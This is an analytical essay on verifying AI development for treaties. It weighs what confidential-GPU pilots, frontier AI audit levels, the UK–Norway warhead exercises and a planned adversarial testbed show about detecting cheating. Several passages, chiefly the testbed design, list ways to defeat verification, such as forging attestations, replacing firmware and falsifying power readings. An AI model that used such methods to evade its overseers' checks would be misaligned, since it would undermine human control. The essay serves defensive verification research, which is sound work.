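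The result depends heavily on the 20% figure, which in turn depends on the testers' skill, budget and time.

| Chance that a weak scheme survives the test | Belief after a pass |
|---|---|
| 80% | 35% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 20% | 68% |
| 5% | 90% |
| 2% | 96% |

A company could hire inexperienced testers for a week and truthfully advertise that its scheme had survived an adversarial test. Outsiders need to know who attacked the scheme, with what equipment and for how long.

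Selective publication also weakens the evidence. Suppose the organisers run three independent tests and publish only a passing result. A weak scheme would have about a 49% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.8³), so a published pass would raise the belief only to 47%.

The starting belief of 30% also needs justification. It is much too high for unmodified current hardware in its owner's possession, because academics with physical access to a server have already obtained misleading attestations. It might be reasonable for a scheme with additional physical safeguards.

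In the calculation, a scheme is also either resistant or not, although it may stop a company and fail against a state. A pass becomes weaker evidence if someone later finds a better attack.

Cooperative trials can provide a little evidence about security, because careful engineers may build systems that both run smoothly and resist attack. If attack-resistant schemes passed a cooperative trial 95% of the time and weak ones 85%, a pass would raise the estimated probability that a scheme is resistant from 30% to 32%. The details of a successful pilot can also lower confidence in its security. The evaluation in the Gemini pilots ran successfully, but Google's own services verified the attestation report. Learning this should have made someone less confident in that set-up as a check on Google.

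### Which claims the pilots support

| Claim | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Workable | The Gemini pilots ran a commercial model on secret prompts in a GPU enclave | A trial on a large cluster |
| Affordable | The 2024 pilot took 28 minutes, and separate tests of confidential GPUs found slowdowns from almost nothing to more than half | The staff time and legal costs of a full evaluation |
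| Acceptable to the parties | Google, AVERI and a government institute entrusted real secrets to an enclave | The consent of a rival state or a reluctant company |
| Resistant to attack | Almost none from the pilots | Attacks by an independent team that holds the hardware |

The evidence that the schemes work carries over best to a treaty, because software that crashes for a willing operator will also crash for an unwilling one. But an unwilling operator could also deliberately cause problems, such as delays and faults that look accidental.

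The pilots' cost figures are probably too low for a treaty, because the pilots did not need guards, seals or inspectors, and nobody had to investigate whether a failed check was a bug or an attempt to cheat.

All the evidence that parties would accept such an arrangement comes from volunteers. Google helped choose the arrangement and kept its weights in its own cloud, while AVERI accepted some code it could not inspect. Inspectors from a rival state might refuse these terms, and Google might not let them in.

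### How strong the opponent is

Ansari divides possible cheaters into three tiers. Tier 1 consists of commercial actors, who want to avoid licensing costs or reporting duties. They would mostly use software, for example by restructuring a workload so that a classifier doesn't recognise it. Properly enforced secure boot and signed firmware can in principle stop many of their attacks on the chip itself.

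Under Ansari's standards, cheating should be unprofitable for the first two tiers and detectable when states attempt it, but the pilots tested neither standard. The closest public work to a Tier 1 test of the GPU is by Gu and colleagues, who probed the H100's firewall and found that it held. The academics' physical attack, which succeeded, was closer to a Tier 2 test. No public test appears to come close to Tier 3.

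A pilot like Google's is therefore more useful to a domestic regulator than to a treaty body. A regulator would mostly face Tier 1 companies, and it can also demand documents, question staff and impose fines. A treaty body would face Tier 3 without most of those powers.

### What auditors would have to check for themselves

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to grade the confidence that an outside audit of an AI company can provide. At each higher level, auditors take less on trust. Miles Brundage, who led the work, is at AVERI, one of the evaluators in the Gemini pilots.

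| Level | Duration | What auditors still assume | Estimated cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Most of the company's statements are true | $300,000–600,000 | Possible already |
| 2, moderate | Months | The company isn't actively deceiving them, and the areas they sample are representative | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
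| 3, high | Several years | Their monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Nobody has a completely new way to cheat or a way to break well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain, and the two 2027 dates depend on large investments starting soon. They say levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Even at level 3, they write, a party that expected the company to take every chance to deceive auditors would not rely on the result when the stakes were very high.

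They call Level 4 "treaty-grade" and suggest that an agreement between the United States and China might need it. Auditors at this level would use hardware attestation and destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Several independent teams would make unannounced inspections, and whistleblowers could earn a bounty for revealing hidden computing power. Other testers would attack the verification tools.

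The Gemini pilots used hardware attestation, one of the tools listed for level 4, but the evaluation was closer to level 1, in which outsiders run private tests on a particular system. A level 2 audit would also confirm that the tested model was the one in public use, for example by comparing statistical patterns in the two models' outputs; the pilots didn't include this check. Adding attestation to an audit therefore doesn't make it treaty-grade if the auditors still have to trust that they are testing the right model.

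Brundage and colleagues recommend early pilots of level 3 audits and, later, level 4 audits, because they expect practice to speed up development. A cooperative trial could help auditors learn the procedures for level 4, but it would support a claim of level 4 assurance only if it also included attacks on the verification tools.

### The UK–Norway warhead exercises

Arms-control researchers have compared a friendly trial with one in which the two sides had opposing priorities. Since 2007, the United Kingdom and Norway have studied how inspectors could confirm that a country had dismantled a nuclear warhead without learning how to build one. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) reports on exercises held in Norway in 2008 and 2009. They simulated a treaty between two invented countries, nuclear-armed Torland and non-nuclear Luvania. Norwegians played the Torland hosts and Britons played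 the Luvanian inspectors, the reverse of their countries' real positions. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the warhead's plutonium.

The organisers told both teams that the process was collaborative. The inspectors sealed containers, photographed the seals and used a jointly designed detector that showed only a green or red light. The detector confirmed the expected material all four times. The inspectors praised the host's cooperation and reported high confidence that the declared object had gone through the dismantlement process.

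The same report lists reasons for doubt:

- The host supplied the equipment inside the facility, and nobody checked it for tampering.
- Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal properly.
- The participants noticed several points where the host could have diverted material or faked a measurement, but nobody tried it.
- None of the measures could confirm that the object was the declared type of bomb.

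The researchers call the last of these the initialisation problem. It resembles the missing model check in the Gemini pilots. In both cases, the inspectors could follow an object through an agreed process but had to trust the host's account of what the object was.

In December 2010 the organisers reused the same treaty documents with different instructions. The United Kingdom now played the host, at a site belonging to its Atomic Weapons Establishment. The organisers asked the host team to put security first and to respond to requests instead of offering help (UK-Norway Initiative, *The United Kingdom - Norway Initiative*, 2012).

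The host refused to provide maps, building plans or details of the weapon's container. It allowed two visits, each with four inspectors and a limit of 75 minutes, much of which the inspectors spent changing into protective clothing. The host's staff also supplied and operated all the equipment. The host made one concession, letting the inspectors pick a random sample of its seals to take away and test. The inspectors completed the visit but could not identify the routes someone might use to remove material, and they had low confidence in the results.

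Besides the instructions, the 2010 exercise differed in covering a short preliminary visit instead of a whole dismantlement, at a different site and with the countries' roles reversed. The organisers asked the host to be guarded, but not to cheat. The comparison therefore suggests that an uncooperative host reduces what inspectors can learn, but it doesn't show how often they would catch a dishonest one. The inspectors' confidence was high in one exercise and low in the other, and neither tested whether that level of confidence was justified.

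A later paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), distinguishes trust in the other side from confidence in one's own ability to detect a change in its behaviour. It argues that verification must produce high confidence "regardless of the level of trust", and warns that familiarity can lead people to mistake one for the other. The same could happen in an AI pilot. AVERI's willingness to accept code it could not inspect may partly have reflected trust in Google.

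The cooperative work still improved the technology. In 2012 the team tested its detector on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, then modified it to improve its accuracy. An adversarial test would not have been very useful before the team had corrected the detector's ordinary errors.

### Designing an adversarial demonstration

The closest existing plan is for a testbed run by Lucid Computing, a start-up that develops verification tools. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project with two eight-GPU H100 servers at a government-funded research institute. The servers will run real workloads while Lucid's system gathers evidence about where the GPUs are, how the institute uses them and which model they have loaded.

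The institute controls the testing, and Lucid does not see the test plan in advance. The red team's attacks include replacing firmware, forging attestations, falsifying power readings and physical tampering. Both sides must agree on publication rules before testing begins, and the published results will include any failures.

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering company Amodo, describes the testbed as already in operation. Amodo is building its own pilot, which uses network taps and repeated calculations on a rack of H200s. Neither post reports any test results. Lucid says its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack", because nobody has worked out how to extend it from two servers to 100,000 GPUs and it can't detect undeclared chips.

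Lucid's pass criteria are also incomplete. Estimates of computation from power readings must be within 10%, and the system must detect unauthorised moves of GPUs and excess network traffic, but the published criteria set no target for detecting a forged model attestation. Lucid must also fix every serious vulnerability the testers find, but this wouldn't show that the repaired system is secure, so the testers would need to attack it again.

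A demonstration for a treaty could use a stricter design:

1. **Owner-held hardware.** The opposing team receives the servers in its own laboratory several months before the test, with spare chips that it can destroy. A test in a cloud company's building would leave out the physical access that matters most.
2. **A paid opposing team.** The inspecting party chooses the team and gives it the full design. The team earns a bonus for every false report that the verifier accepts. A first stage could allow only software attacks, a second commercial laboratory equipment, and a third a state laboratory. The result would then show which of Ansari's tiers the scheme had resisted.
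3. **Preset pass criteria.** The inspectors receive, say, 40 reports, of which 20 are false, without knowing which. To pass, they must reject all 20 false reports and accept at least 19 of the honest ones. The honest reports are necessary because a verifier that rejected everything would catch every cheat.
4. **Published failures.** The organisers announce each test before it starts, so they can't quietly drop a bad result. They publish every successful attack along with the team's budget, equipment and time, after giving the chipmaker a chance to fix the flaw.

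Even if the scheme caught all 20 false reports, some doubt would remain, because a scheme that misses 14% of false reports would still catch 20 in a row about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). This calculation assumes that the attacks are independent. If the team used the same method 20 times, the inspectors would mostly learn about that one method.

Publication would be hardest in the third stage. A state laboratory that discovered how to forge reports might save the method for later and claim that its attack had failed. Each state would therefore learn most from its own laboratory's attacks on the kind of hardware its rival uses. It would first have to obtain that hardware, which could be difficult for a country under export controls.
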